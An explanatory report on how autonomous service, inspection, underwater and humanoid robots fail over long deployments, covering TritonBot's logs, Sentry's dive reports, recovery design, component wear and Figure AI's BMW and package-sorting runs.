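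Nick Hawes, the lead author of the main STRANDS paper, later worked on AutoInspect, software that sends a robot on scheduled inspection rounds. Staniaszek, Hawes and colleagues ran it on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, for 49 days at a test site and 35 days in the hall of the JET fusion reactor in Oxfordshire. The longest uninterrupted stretches were 14 and 15 days, so neither beat the STRANDS record. The main advance was in where the robot could work and how quickly the team could set it up. Spot could already climb stairs and dock with its charger when the team bought it, and they could start the first autonomous mission less than an hour after arriving at a new site. At JET, it collected data twice a day while avoiding obstacles and staff dismantling the reactor, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's statement *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*.

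### TritonBot, a receptionist and tour guide

TritonBot greeted visitors in a research building at the University of California San Diego, remembered their faces, asked them trivia questions and offered them a tour. Its developers built it partly to find out how such robots fail. They also built BoxBot, a cheaper version with a cardboard upper body, so that one robot could work while the other was under repair.

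*Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Wang, 2020) describes three deployments. In the February 2018 deployment, two robots worked for 108.7 hours over 18 days and spent 22.1 of them talking to people or showing them around. One of the robots, BoxBot, did most of the work, covering 15.5 of the 18 days. A student watched the robots throughout and never had to press the emergency stop.

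There were plenty of smaller failures:

- **Hardware.** BoxBot ran its batteries too low and ruined them, after which they lasted ten minutes instead of about 12 hours. TritonBot's charging port failed and one of its casters worked loose. BoxBot's camera stopped responding about every three days until the team replaced it.
- **Network and software.** TritonBot lost its wireless connection about every three days. The program that controlled its behaviour also froze three times while waiting for a logging service to respond.
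- **Navigation.** The robots completed 97.4% of 1,722 trips between locations. Of the 44 that failed, 32 ran out of time and eight failed because something, usually a person, was in the way. Operators cancelled another three.
- **Conversation.** When TritonBot asked "May I ask what is your name?", some visitors said yes, and it replied "Nice to meet you, Yes." It also tried to strike up a conversation with a clock.

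In the summer of 2019, the team left both robots in rooms with restricted access, where the robots offered trivia questions but never moved. TritonBot's computer failed in July and stayed down for three weeks until a developer reset it. BoxBot ran for 2,431 hours without a recorded failure, though it spent less than four of those hours with people. Wang lists BoxBot's mean time between failures (MTBF) as 2,431 hours, but a run with no failures can only give a lower limit. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a robot with a true MTBF of 811 hours still has a 5% chance of running for 2,431 hours without one. The data therefore support an MTBF of at least about 800 hours for a stationary robot that is mostly left alone.

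The last deployment ran from September to December 2019. TritonBot worked for 195 hours on 44 days, with 17.5 hours of interaction, and the operator's log has 46 entries. Sorted by type, they come to:

| Type of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen by the logging service | 14 | Operator restarted the affected programs each time |
| Other software | 10 | Programs that failed to start, communication errors, robot mistaken about its position |
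| Hardware | 6 | Laser scanner stopped sending data, battery flat, arm drooped |
| People handling the robot, and the after-effects | 12 | Microphone muted, head turned aside, emergency stop pressed |
| Planned pauses and adjustments | 4 | Event in the hallway, robot turned to face more visitors |

The sorting is approximate because the operator often only guessed that a stranger had touched the robot. But a single software fault, in the logging, clearly caused almost a third of the entries, and visitors touching the robot caused twice as many as the hardware did. The logging fault had returned after a software library was updated, and Wang deliberately left it in place to study as an example of a repeated failure.

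Wang gives an MTBF of 56.1 hours for February 2018 and 57.0 hours for autumn 2019. These figures are hard to reconcile with the log. At 57 hours per failure, 195 working hours would contain three or four failures, but the logging service alone froze the robot 14 times. Wang may have used calendar time. The log covers 74 days, or 1,776 hours, enough for about 31 failures at that rate. It has 42 entries that describe a problem, or one every 4.6 working hours. By Wang's figures, repairs became 39% faster between the two deployments. This is a more believable sign of progress, since the team had spent the interval working on tools for managing and testing the software.

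Robots since TritonBot have worked in public or outdoors for longer, usually with staff who expected to repair them. Two units of Yui, a humanlike android that visitors met at Expo 2025 in Osaka, ran for a total of about 1,131 hours over six months. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports several motor and mechanical faults, which the team handled by replacing parts and adjusting software. When a fault was too serious for that, the exhibit closed for several days. The batteries eventually stopped lasting a full day, so the team ran Yui from an external power supply for the final two weeks.

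*ALFRED* (2026) describes a plant-monitoring robot that completed every monthly forest survey for a year. Its developers required from the start that it be repairable between visits. Its battery wore out, and the team replaced it partway through the year. BoxBot and Yui also had battery trouble.

### Sentry's dive reports

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea science. A typical dive lasts 12 to 24 hours, after which the crew recovers the vehicle to a ship, so it doesn't work for weeks without a break. During a dive, nobody can reach it to restart it by hand.

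After each dive, the operators write a report with a short account of what happened. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) analysed the reports for dives 300 to 750. These dives run from the start of standardised reporting to 2024 and cover about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 km. Thierauf and Scheutz know of no larger published analysis of failures in real robot deployments.

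| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

The researchers count any departure from the plan as a failure event, even a change forced by the weather. By this definition, 43% of dives had at least one. One dive was affected for every 28 hours of operation, but only one was aborted for every 225 hours. The 43% figure alone would make Sentry seem unreliable, but 95% of missions succeeded, partly because a lot of work went into rescuing them.

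Thierauf and Scheutz describe each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The cause can be hardware, software, the environment or human error. The condition covers whether the failure was constant or intermittent, whether it occurred before, during or after some state of the vehicle, and whether that state caused it or merely coincided with it. The effect is "abortive" if it ends the mission, "deviative" if the vehicle does something other than what was planned, and "degradative" if the vehicle still behaves normally but is deteriorating.

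The condition matters because the same symptom can need different repairs. If a sensor stops sending data halfway through every dive, water may be getting in at depth, and replacing the seals would fix it. But somebody may instead have set the sensor to switch off after a few hours, and then the setting needs changing.

Hardware was the most common cause, which is unsurprising for a machine that works under great pressure, but it caused no more than half of the failures. Thierauf and Scheutz do not publish the share of failures from each cause. The software faults included duplicate processes that cut off data from critical sensors, and the human mistakes included survey points entered in the wrong place. Most failures were intermittent, though more than one in five were constant.

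Dive 510 shows how a small hardware problem can affect a mission. Sentry was surveying water chemistry at a site called Cathedral Hill, following parallel lines 25 metres apart at heights from 5 to 40 metres. The crew had attached a methane sensor to the outside of the vehicle, which caused more drag on one side. Above 0.6 metres per second, the uneven drag interfered with steering and Sentry drifted off its lines. It still covered all the planned heights and returned on time, and the operators limited later surveys to 0.6 metres per second or less.

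In the taxonomy's terms, the cause was hardware, the condition was travelling faster than 0.6 metres per second, and the effect was deviative. One could also call the cause a human mistake, since a person chose where to put the sensor. The condition is the most useful part of the description. A check of the thrusters and the sensor would have found both working, but a planner that knew about the speed limit could have kept the vehicle on course.

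Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did most of the classification. They agreed on 68% of 387 categorisations, and the researchers resolved the other 123 by hand. Because the researchers reviewed only the disagreements, any case where both models made the same mistake is still wrong in the results. The counts of aborted and completed dives are probably more reliable than the causes, because a report normally makes clear whether the mission ended early, while even the people who were there are often unsure what caused a fault.

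### Restarting software automatically

Many of these faults go away if somebody restarts the right program. A watchdog is a separate program or circuit that checks whether another part of the system is working and automatically restarts it if not.

In *Robotic Reliability Engineering* (2019), Wang, Liu and colleagues describe several automatic recovery measures they built into TritonBot. One script regularly tried to reach a well-known website and reset the wireless connection if it couldn't. After the team installed it, the recurring loss of connection stopped being a problem. Other software restarted any program that crashed.

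Restarts work only if a program starts again in a clean state and the programs that depend on it can wait. Wang and colleagues also recommend letting a faulty program crash visibly instead of hiding the error. Watchdogs can still hide a problem. TritonBot's speech recognition crashed every few hours for some time because of a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. The robot carried on so well that the developers noticed only when they found the restarts in the logs.

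A simple watchdog that only checks for crashed programs would have missed the logging fault, because the behaviour program was still running and waiting for a reply that never came. A better watchdog requires each program to report progress at regular intervals and restarts any program that stops reporting. The behaviour program should also have been able to continue without the logging service, since a robot can greet visitors without keeping a record of it.

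Some hardware also needs restarting. TritonBot's laser scanner sometimes stopped sending data although its power and cable were intact, and it recovered only when someone switched the whole robot off and on. Wang suggests giving each device its own programmable circuit breaker so that the robot can restart a single device without human help.

### A low battery, step by step

If a restart is not enough, the robot tries other recovery behaviours, usually starting with the quickest and least disruptive. In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk distinguish problems that a robot can solve, problems that it can only report, and problems that it never notices. When their software detects a solvable problem while the robot is working, it interrupts the job and starts a recovery behaviour. If that fails, or if the problem is too serious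 for the robot to solve, the software calls an operator.

Suppose cold weather has drained an inspection robot's battery faster than planned, leaving it with 15% of its charge. It needs 18% to finish its round and 8% to drive straight back to its charger. The numbers are invented, but the steps combine methods from several of these robots.

1. The battery monitor compares 15% with 18% and stops the round. The robot saves its place in the plan. In AutoInspect, as Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier paper on the system, the monitor also blocks any new mission until the robot has gone to charge.
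2. The robot needs only 8% to get back, so it can still solve the problem itself and sets off.
3. A pallet blocks the corridor. The navigation software temporarily removes that corridor from its map and looks for the next shortest route, which needs 11%. The robot takes it. If the detour had needed 16%, the robot would have stopped where it was and called for help while it still had power to send the message.
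4. The robot reaches the charger with 4% left and fails to connect. It backs away and tries again, up to five times.
5. If it connects, it charges and returns to the saved point in its plan, after checking that the remaining tasks still make sense. If all five attempts fail, it alerts an operator and shuts down before it damages the battery.

TritonBot's docking program stopped after five failed attempts and reported the failure. Originally, a higher-level program then detected that the battery was still low and immediately started docking again. When the charging port was broken, TritonBot kept driving back and forth until the student on duty noticed. Each program worked as intended, but the way they interacted was faulty. The developers changed the software so that the robot shuts down when its battery is low and docking has failed.

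To test cases like this without wastefully breaking a real charging port, Wang and colleagues built RoboVac, a tool that feeds faults into the robot's software. It can report every docking attempt as a failure, kill a program or cut off the network. Developers can then watch whether the robot responds as it should.

Bohne and Kisliuk tested their own system in ten simulated runs of about five hours each, with roughly 14 artificial faults per run. Eight runs finished. In the other two, the robot could not dock, and the software correctly called for help. The software gave the expected response in about 96% of test cases, after the researchers had removed real simulator problems that were not part of the test. This is good evidence that the logic works for faults its designers had listed, but little evidence about problems the robot fails to detect, because the software had a way to detect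 every artificial fault.

### Help from people at a distance

Developers can help a robot remotely only if their connection to it still works during the fault. TritonBot's main computer handled nearly everything at first, so a network fault on it locked the developers out. They added a separate wireless access point for emergency access and gave the hand controller its own receiver. A tablet showed them the robot's camera view and battery level, and the robot emailed them a summary every night.

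The help is often brief. In trials of legged robots that mapped forests, most interventions required someone to drive the robot by hand for less than 20 seconds or five metres, according to *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025). The robots drove themselves for more than 90% of the mission time. This is little work for an operator who is already watching, but if someone has to find the operator first, a 20-second fix can easily take half an hour. A site with one robot and no dedicated operator therefore gains less from remote help than a control room where operators oversee fifty robots.

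People may be unable to help a robot underwater. On several of Sentry's dives, its navigation sensors stopped giving sensible readings and nobody on the surface could correct its position, so the only choice was to abort.

### Logs and updates that can be undone

A log lets engineers reconstruct a fault after the robot has recovered from it. TritonBot recorded its decisions, movements, speech, battery level, network quality and every manual command, which came to about 23 megabytes a day when compressed. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises care homes to plan from the start to record missed dockings, network drops, clocks that drift apart, and how long each recovery takes. Clock drift matters because the log may put an effect before its cause if, for example, the camera's clock is two seconds behind the motor controller's.

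Logging can cause failures. It froze TritonBot 14 times, and in October 2019 it took up so much disk space that the operator had to delete all the logs on the robot. A sensible design copies old logs elsewhere, limits the disk space logs can use and never makes the robot wait for a record to be saved.

The logs are most useful when engineers can connect a change in behaviour with a change in software. Wang's team put each of TritonBot's 41 software components in its own container, a package that includes the other software the component needs. They also kept the full history of the robot's configuration. If a new version of one component caused problems, they could return it to the previous version without changing the other 40.

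Rolling back may cause a second failure if the new version has saved data in a format that the old one cannot read, so TritonBot's developers used a format that both old and new programs could read. Rollback also cannot fix hardware problems such as a drained battery or a loose caster, but it is a quick way to tell a software fault from a mechanical one.

### How far the logs can be trusted

A good log shows which faults a particular machine had and how often, which is enough to decide what to fix. For example, 20 of TritonBot's 44 failed trips in February 2018 involved just two stretches of its route, in a wide aisle where visitors often stood in its way. The developers later had the robot record how long each stretch took and avoid the slow ones.

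The 97.4% success rate would not carry over to another building because it depends on the aisle, the visitors and the time limit for each trip. Even similar robots can have different records. In the summer of 2019, BoxBot ran without a recorded failure while TritonBot, with nearly the same software, was out of service for three weeks.

For Sentry, 24 aborted dives out of 445 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 7.9% for the abort rate, if the dives are treated as independent and equally risky. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a different vehicle or crew, or for changes to Sentry over the years the reports cover.

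Faults that nobody recorded are a bigger problem, because no calculation can recover them. In October 2019, somebody muted TritonBot's microphone. The robot kept greeting people for a whole day without detecting any replies, and its software could not distinguish a muted microphone from quiet visitors. The operator found the cause the next afternoon. If the robot had been watched less closely, its log might have shown a month of perfect operation. Adding sensors and checks therefore often increases the number of recorded faults, even though the robot is no worse than before.

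Near misses are particularly easy to overlook. In February 2018, a child tried to put a foot under one of the robots. The robot slowed down at once, and the child stepped back. Wang could report this because a student saw it. A log of the robot's speed would have shown only a brief slowdown in a hallway, which happened many times a day.

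## Figure 02 on a BMW production line

The published records of TritonBot and Sentry describe in detail what went wrong, whereas companies that put robots in factories usually publish totals. Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure AI, loaded sheet metal at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment with more than 1,250 hours of runtime, in which the robots loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars.

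### The job and its targets

The robot picked parts from racks or bins and set them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Ordinary industrial arms then welded them together. Each cycle used three different parts, and a person normally does the job, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. The robot had two seconds to place parts to within 5 mm. It walked an estimated 1.2 million steps in all, or about 40 per car.

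Figure AI set three targets:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds in total, of which 37 for loading |
| Correct placement | All three parts correct in more than 99% of cycles, per shift |
| Interventions | None per shift |

The company did not publish how well the robots met any of these targets. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) points out the omission. BGR's *Humanoid AI Robot Retired After Working On Over 30,000 BMW X3 Cars* wrongly presents the 99% target as a measured result.

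The 99% placement target is fairly strict. If errors on the three parts are independent, the robot can misplace no more than about one part in 300. A robot that only just met the target would have misloaded parts in about 300 of 30,000 cycles. The published totals might look the same if it had misloaded parts in 3,000 cycles and a worker had straightened them each time. Figure AI does not say whether it counts a part as "loaded" only when the robot loaded it correctly and without help.

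Figure AI is just as vague about hardware, reporting "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. Five failures in 1,250 hours would mean an MTBF of 250 hours, and 25 failures would mean 50 hours. At a constant failure rate, the robot would break down in about 4% of ten-hour shifts in the first case and 18% in the second.

BMW Group gives the same totals in its own statement and considers the pilot a success, but it does not publish success or intervention rates either. BMW has its own production records, so its agreement is some evidence that the totals are correct, although its press office may simply have repeated Figure AI's numbers.

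### How many robots worked, and when

BMW first tried Figure 02 at Spartanburg for several weeks in 2024. Torka announced the result for BMW in *Successful test of humanoid robots at BMW Group Plant Spartanburg* and added that no Figure robots were at the plant at that point.

In February 2025, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, checked this with a BMW spokesperson. Only one robot was working at a time, and until sometime in March it practised outside production hours. It then moved to live production, where it still worked alone on the same task. A company video from that spring shows a second robot standing idle beside the first.

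Later reports disagree on the number of robots. Assembly Magazine counted two in November 2025, but *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW's U.S. Assembly Plant* (Weber, 2026), in the same magazine, describes a single one. BMW's statement also refers to "the robot". Most likely, the plant had at least two and used one at a time.

The length of the deployment is also slightly uncertain. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* gives ten months in BMW's own words and 11 in a quotation from Adcock. The difference matters less than how much of that time the robot spent in regular production. 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits Figure AI's separate mention of "six months of daily runtime". Eleven months of such shifts would have come to roughly 2,400 hours, so the robot cannot have worked full shifts for the whole deployment.

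### Comparing the runtime with the work

At the target speed of 84 seconds per cycle, 30,000 cycles take 700 hours. The reported runtime was 1,250 hours, or an average of 150 seconds per cycle. The target speed therefore leaves about 550 hours of the runtime unexplained.

The totals fit several explanations, alone or combined. The robot may have been slow, or it may have met the 84-second target every time and spent 44% of its runtime waiting for parts, the fixture or a stopped line. Some of the hours may have been practice, or the company may have counted a second robot that was switched on but idle. A log of when each cycle started and ended, and the reason for each pause, would show which of these happened.

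What the runtime can show about durability also depends on the number of robots. One robot that ran for 1,250 hours had twice as long to wear out as each of two robots that ran for 625 hours.

### The forearm

Hardware failed most often in the forearm. The forearm had to fit three directions of wrist movement into a narrow space, and tightly packed motors and electronics are hard to cool. In Figure 02, it also contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist's motors, and cables that flexed when the wrist moved.

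Figure AI does not say which of these parts failed or how often. A cracked solder joint on a hot board and a broken strand in a cable can look the same from outside, because the wrist stops responding in both cases. Every wrist motor depended on the board, so one fault there could disable the whole wrist.

For Figure 03, the next model, engineers removed both the distribution board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer. This should make the wrist more reliable because fewer parts can fail. As an invented example, suppose that over 1,000 hours the board has a 97% chance of surviving, the cables 95%, and each of three motor controllers 99%. If the wrist needs all five parts and they fail independently, its chance of surviving is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99³, or about 89%. Without the board and cables, it rises to about 97%.

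The real gain may be smaller, since the motor controllers now have to handle the communication. Figure AI's account gives no failure rates for either wrist, and Figure 03's 200-hour run, described in the next section, involved a different job. But removing an unreliable part is usually better than replacing it regularly, because it also removes the need for inspections and spares.

### How heat, bending and load age a robot

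When a cable bends, the copper strands on the outside of the curve stretch and those on the inside compress. Repeated bending lengthens tiny cracks until strands break. The remaining strands then carry more current and run hotter. Before the cable fails completely, it may lose contact only in certain positions. *Friction and Wear Mechanism Analysis of Polymer Flexible Cable* explains that cables also rub against each other as the robot moves, which wears through the insulation.

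In *Research on parameterized modeling and mechanical characteristics of shearer cables*, researchers bent a cable for coal-cutting machines over 40 days and recorded broken circuits and short circuits by about 141,000 bends. Their computer model predicted a life of about 151,000 bends, a good match at 7% more, though for one type of cable under a steady, known load. If one of Figure 02's wrists flexed twice for each of 90,000 parts, it would have bent 180,000 times. A mining cable is too different from a wrist cable to show how long the wrist cable would last, but a factory robot can reach large numbers of bends within months.

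Gears wear because their teeth slide against each other under load. As the gaps between the teeth widen, the joint gains backlash, the angle it can turn before the teeth meet. *X2-N (2026)*, a paper on a humanoid that can switch between feet and wheels, reports that backlash in an ankle joint grew from about 5 to 50 arcminutes with extended use. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree.)

Running hours alone are a poor measure of this wear, because it also depends on load. In tests for *BiPathCPG (2026)*, a gearbox ran for 12 hours with negligible wear at a peak torque of about 8 newton-metres. With a longer arm and a peak of about 28 newton-metres, a gear stripped after 45 minutes.

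Repeated pressure damages bearings. In the RV reducer, a compact gearbox common in industrial arms, rollers press on the crankshaft so often that small pits form and flakes of metal break away. *An Investigation of the Contact Fatigue Characteristics of an RV Reducer Crankshaft* identifies this damage as a limit on accuracy and service life. Grease slows the damage by keeping the metal surfaces apart, but heat thins and oxidises the grease, and loose particles make it mildly abrasive.

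However, friction does not always rise steadily. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion (2022)* describes a 57-hour test of two plastic actuators under loads recorded from a walking robot. Efficiency fell by 3.5% over the first eight to ten hours, perhaps because plastic dust built up in the gears, and then returned almost to its original level. Backlash grew throughout the test at about 0.00025 radians an hour, so monitoring only power consumption would have missed the wear.

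Motors also heat up when they are not moving. Holding a heavy part in place takes torque, and therefore current, and the heat in the motor's windings rises with the square of the current. Hot copper has more resistance, so the same current then produces even more heat. In the plastic actuators, the windings had to stay below 100 °C to avoid early failure. Based on the published measurements, 20 watts of heat in a 25 °C room would eventually bring them to about 70 °C with the cooling fans on and 180 °C with the fans off. The same motor could safely take 22 amperes for two seconds, but only 9.2 amperes for 20 seconds. A movement that works in a short demonstration can therefore overheat the motor over a full shift.

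Sensors drift as temperatures change and mountings shift. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 70 cm away appears about 12 mm from its true position, which is more than twice the tolerance at BMW. Figure AI built calibration tools for use at the plant so that different robots would perform alike.

As a battery ages, its capacity falls and its internal resistance rises, which worsens the voltage sag described earlier. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that Figure 03 works for four to five hours and that another robot can take over while it charges. With a battery at 80% of its original capacity, Figure 03 would work for only 3.2 to four hours, and the robots would have to change places more often.

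### From a loose joint to a misplaced part

For small angles, the error at the fingertip is roughly the joint's backlash in radians multiplied by the distance from the joint to the fingertip:

error = distance × backlash

Figure AI's account gives no backlash measurements, so this example uses numbers from *X2-N*. That robot's longer arm reaches 0.68 m from the shoulder. If its shoulder has 5 arcminutes (0.00145 radians) of backlash when new, the fingertip can move by 0.68 × 0.00145 m, or about 1 mm. If the shoulder wears as much as the robot's ankle did, to 50 arcminutes, this movement grows to almost 10 mm.

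Other joints add to this. The elbow and wrist distances in the table are invented.

| Joint | Distance to fingertip | Error at 5 arcminutes | Error at 50 arcminutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 0.68 m | 1.0 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Elbow | 0.40 m | 0.6 mm | 5.8 mm |
| Wrist | 0.15 m | 0.2 mm | 2.2 mm |
| All three in the same direction | | 1.8 mm | 17.9 mm |

A new arm is well within the 5 mm tolerance and a worn one is far outside it. Backlash of 25 arcminutes in the shoulder alone would reach the 5 mm limit, as would 14 arcminutes in each of three joints. The wrist appears to add little error here, but if the robot holds a metal sheet that sticks out another 50 cm, 50 arcminutes of wrist backlash can move the far edge by more than 9 mm.

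These are worst cases. Gravity often holds the gear teeth against one side, so the error stays nearly constant and calibration can remove it. The error changes when the load reverses, for example when the robot changes direction or lets go of a part. A sensor on the motor's side of the gears cannot detect the resulting movement, but one on the output side can. Cameras can also guide the hand to the right place, although two seconds leaves little time for corrections.

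Tests of a real arm give a rough check on the calculation. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite (2025)* tested an arm with five cheap plastic actuators, whose backlash was the main source of steady position error. Over 100 attempts at each of four targets, the hand's position had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm. If those errors followed a bell curve along one direction, about one placement in seven would miss by more than 5 mm.

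Legs may tolerate more backlash than arms. *StaccaToe (2024)*, a paper on a one-legged robot, estimates that backlash in the knee actuator could shift the body by about 6.4 mm, and cites earlier work on a similar robot that coped with about 10 mm. A humanoid could therefore still walk normally after its arms had become too loose for the welding fixture.

### Hardware errors over a long day

*System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that played Mahjong, a game with small tiles, against people. The robot finished 109 of 122 games without human help. Of 20 recorded failures, 11 came from hardware, such as a hand that closed inconsistently, and nine came from perception or reasoning.

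The researchers call hardware a reliability bottleneck, but the sample is too small to show that it causes most failures. Hardware caused 11 of the 20 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%. Software caused all three failures that ended a game for good. The robot misheard a player once and misread tiles twice. Hardware errors were easier to recover from because touch sensors detected bad grasps and the robot could try again, which raised its grasping success rate from 99.2% to 99.8%.

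Minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous running in one day. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the cause. Heat seems more likely than permanent wear, since a worn joint would not recover overnight. The time of onset is also uncertain, because the published curve is smoothed and does not show how many errors each point is based on.

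Many durability tests would end too early to catch such a change. In *ORCA (2025)*, a robot hand grasped a soft toy more than 2,200 times in two and a half hours with no observed decline, and the researchers stopped because they considered this sufficient. *TriFinger (2020)* instead ran a robot finger until something broke. A timing belt lasted 79 days in one experiment and a plastic shell 72 days in another. The developers warn that two tests have no statistical significance, and the finger moved through empty air, but the tests showed which parts to improve.

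A ten-hour shift lasts 36,000 seconds. If two Figure 02 robots took turns at Spartanburg, each may have cooled down before reaching 20,000 seconds. Figure 03 works for four to five hours at a time, which is also less than 20,000 seconds, so charging breaks may protect its motors as well as its battery.

### When to replace a part

The Figure 02 deployment offers little help in setting maintenance intervals. A robot working two ten-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, would run for 5,000 hours a year, so the deployment equals three months of heavy use. Figure AI then retired the model, before its failure rate was likely to show the late rise of the bathtub curve.

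Maintenance teams have three main strategies. In scheduled maintenance, they replace a part after a fixed time or number of movements. In condition-based maintenance, they measure the part and replace it when it reaches a limit. In predictive maintenance, they use measurements to forecast when the part will reach that limit and replace it at a convenient time before then.

Suppose a new shoulder gearbox has 5 arcminutes of backlash and gains one more every 100 hours. After 2,000 hours, the backlash reaches 25 arcminutes and uses up the 5 mm tolerance. The plant then switches to heavier parts, and new gearboxes wear three times as fast.

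| Strategy | Replacement at the normal load | Replacement with heavier parts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, every 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours, with half the useful life left | 1,000 hours, about 330 hours too late |
| Condition-based, at 20 arcminutes | 1,500 hours | 500 hours |
| Predictive, with regular new measurements | Last planned stop before 2,000 hours | Last planned stop before 667 hours |

Scheduled maintenance is the simplest approach and needs no extra sensors. It suits parts with a well-known lifespan, especially if the team measures that lifespan in bends or loads instead of hours. It does not help against random failures, because a new part is just as likely to fail as the old one.

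Condition-based maintenance needs a measurement that changes before the part fails. *StaccaToe* measured backlash by fixing the actuator's output in place, applying torque and recording how far the motor still turned. Vibration can also reveal damage inside a closed gearbox. *Fault Feature Extraction for RV Reducers* explains that a damaged bearing roller strikes the surrounding surfaces at regular intervals, producing vibration at a predictable frequency. This vibration is hard to isolate because an RV reducer has several stages whose vibrations mix. According to *Development of abnormal diagnosis and factory evaluation standards for RV reducer*, an ordinary noise meter misses the occasional knocking of gear teeth, and factories still rely on people to judge it.

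Electronics such as Figure 02's distribution board often fail with little warning. Counting lost messages and recording temperatures may help, but a plant should also keep a spare forearm that a technician can fit quickly.

Predictive maintenance is most useful where an unplanned stop is expensive, as on a car assembly line. Its forecasts can also guide the robot's movements. *RUL-Aware RRT (2026)* plans an arm's path so that its six joints wear out more evenly, on the reasoning that the weakest joint limits the whole arm. If this works perfectly, all six joints wear out at about the same time. The plant can then do one planned overhaul instead of six separate repairs, but a bad forecast could leave it with several joints failing at once.

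A policy can also learn to work with worn joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation (2026)* compares such a policy with one trained for normal joints, testing both on four robots with degraded actuators. The policy trained for worn joints did better in 82% to 94% of conditions, depending on the robot, and raised a robot arm's success rate by 11 to 12 percentage points. This could keep a robot useful until its next planned stop. But as with the worn soles in the earlier friction example, good performance could hide the wear, so the maintenance team would still need to measure the joints.

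## Figure 03's 200-hour package-sorting run

Figure AI published only totals for its robots at BMW, but it livestreamed its next big endurance test, so outsiders could check part of what it reported. In May 2026, its newer Figure 03 humanoids sorted packages at the company's headquarters in San Jose, California. The robots worked for 200 hours and handled 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, and chief executive Brett Adcock reported no failures.

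### Eight days at one conveyor

The run began with an argument on social media. Scott Walter, who works for a robotics investment fund, said that humanoids would be of limited use until they could last an eight-hour shift at human speed. Adcock replied that Figure's robots already did so every day and promised a livestream the next day, as Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* reports. The stream started on Wednesday, 13 May. After eight hours without a reported failure, Figure AI extended the run, first to about a day and eventually to 200 hours.

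One robot at a time stood between a chute and a conveyor belt. It found the barcode on each package, picked the package up and put it on the belt with the barcode facing down. The other robots waited on chargers. A battery lasted about four hours, and then a charged robot took over.

The robots averaged 2.9 seconds per package, close to the three seconds that Figure AI gives for a person. CzechCrunch's *Krade práci skladníkům i streamerům, směje se internet* reported more than 140,000 packages after 112 hours, which also comes to about 2.9 seconds each. The robots therefore didn't slow down noticeably during the run, and they can't have stopped for very long.

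Figure AI also had a robot compete against an intern for ten hours. The intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, a difference of 1.5%. Adcock predicted that no human would ever win again. He may well be right about speed, since the intern got tired and the robot could have kept going. The published scores don't include how many packages each sorted incorrectly.

Viewers saw many mistakes. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, pointed to barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the conveyor. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Howard found the length of the run impressive but thought the robots still looked like a "science project", partly because they did only one small part of what a sorting centre does. The investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship noticed that the conveyor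 was a large loop that kept bringing the same packages back. The total of 249,560 therefore includes repeat handlings of the same packages, which were much less varied than 249,560 separate packages would have been.

Some viewers suspected that a person was controlling the robots remotely. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* describes one robot apparently touching its head, as an operator might to adjust a virtual-reality headset. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation". In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*, he explains that the robot raises its left hand out of the way whenever it turns left for packages. Pain's (2026) blog post *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages*, written during the run, independently describes the same habit and says it kept the arm clear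 of a metal wall. This is a good explanation for the apparent head touch. Proving that nobody ever took control would require the robots' command logs, but there is no solid evidence that anybody did.

### Three meanings of "no failure"

"No failure" could mean that every package ended up the right way round, that the station never stopped working, or that no hardware broke.

The robots made task errors. Pain estimated that they flung about one package in every hundred off the side of the belt. At that rate, they would have lost about 2,500 packages over the whole run, or one every five minutes. This is one viewer's rough guess, and TechRadar's reporter saw only a couple of wrongly sorted packages in a shorter viewing. A warehouse operator would want the error rate more than any other number, but the company's total does not separate correctly handled packages from mishandled ones.

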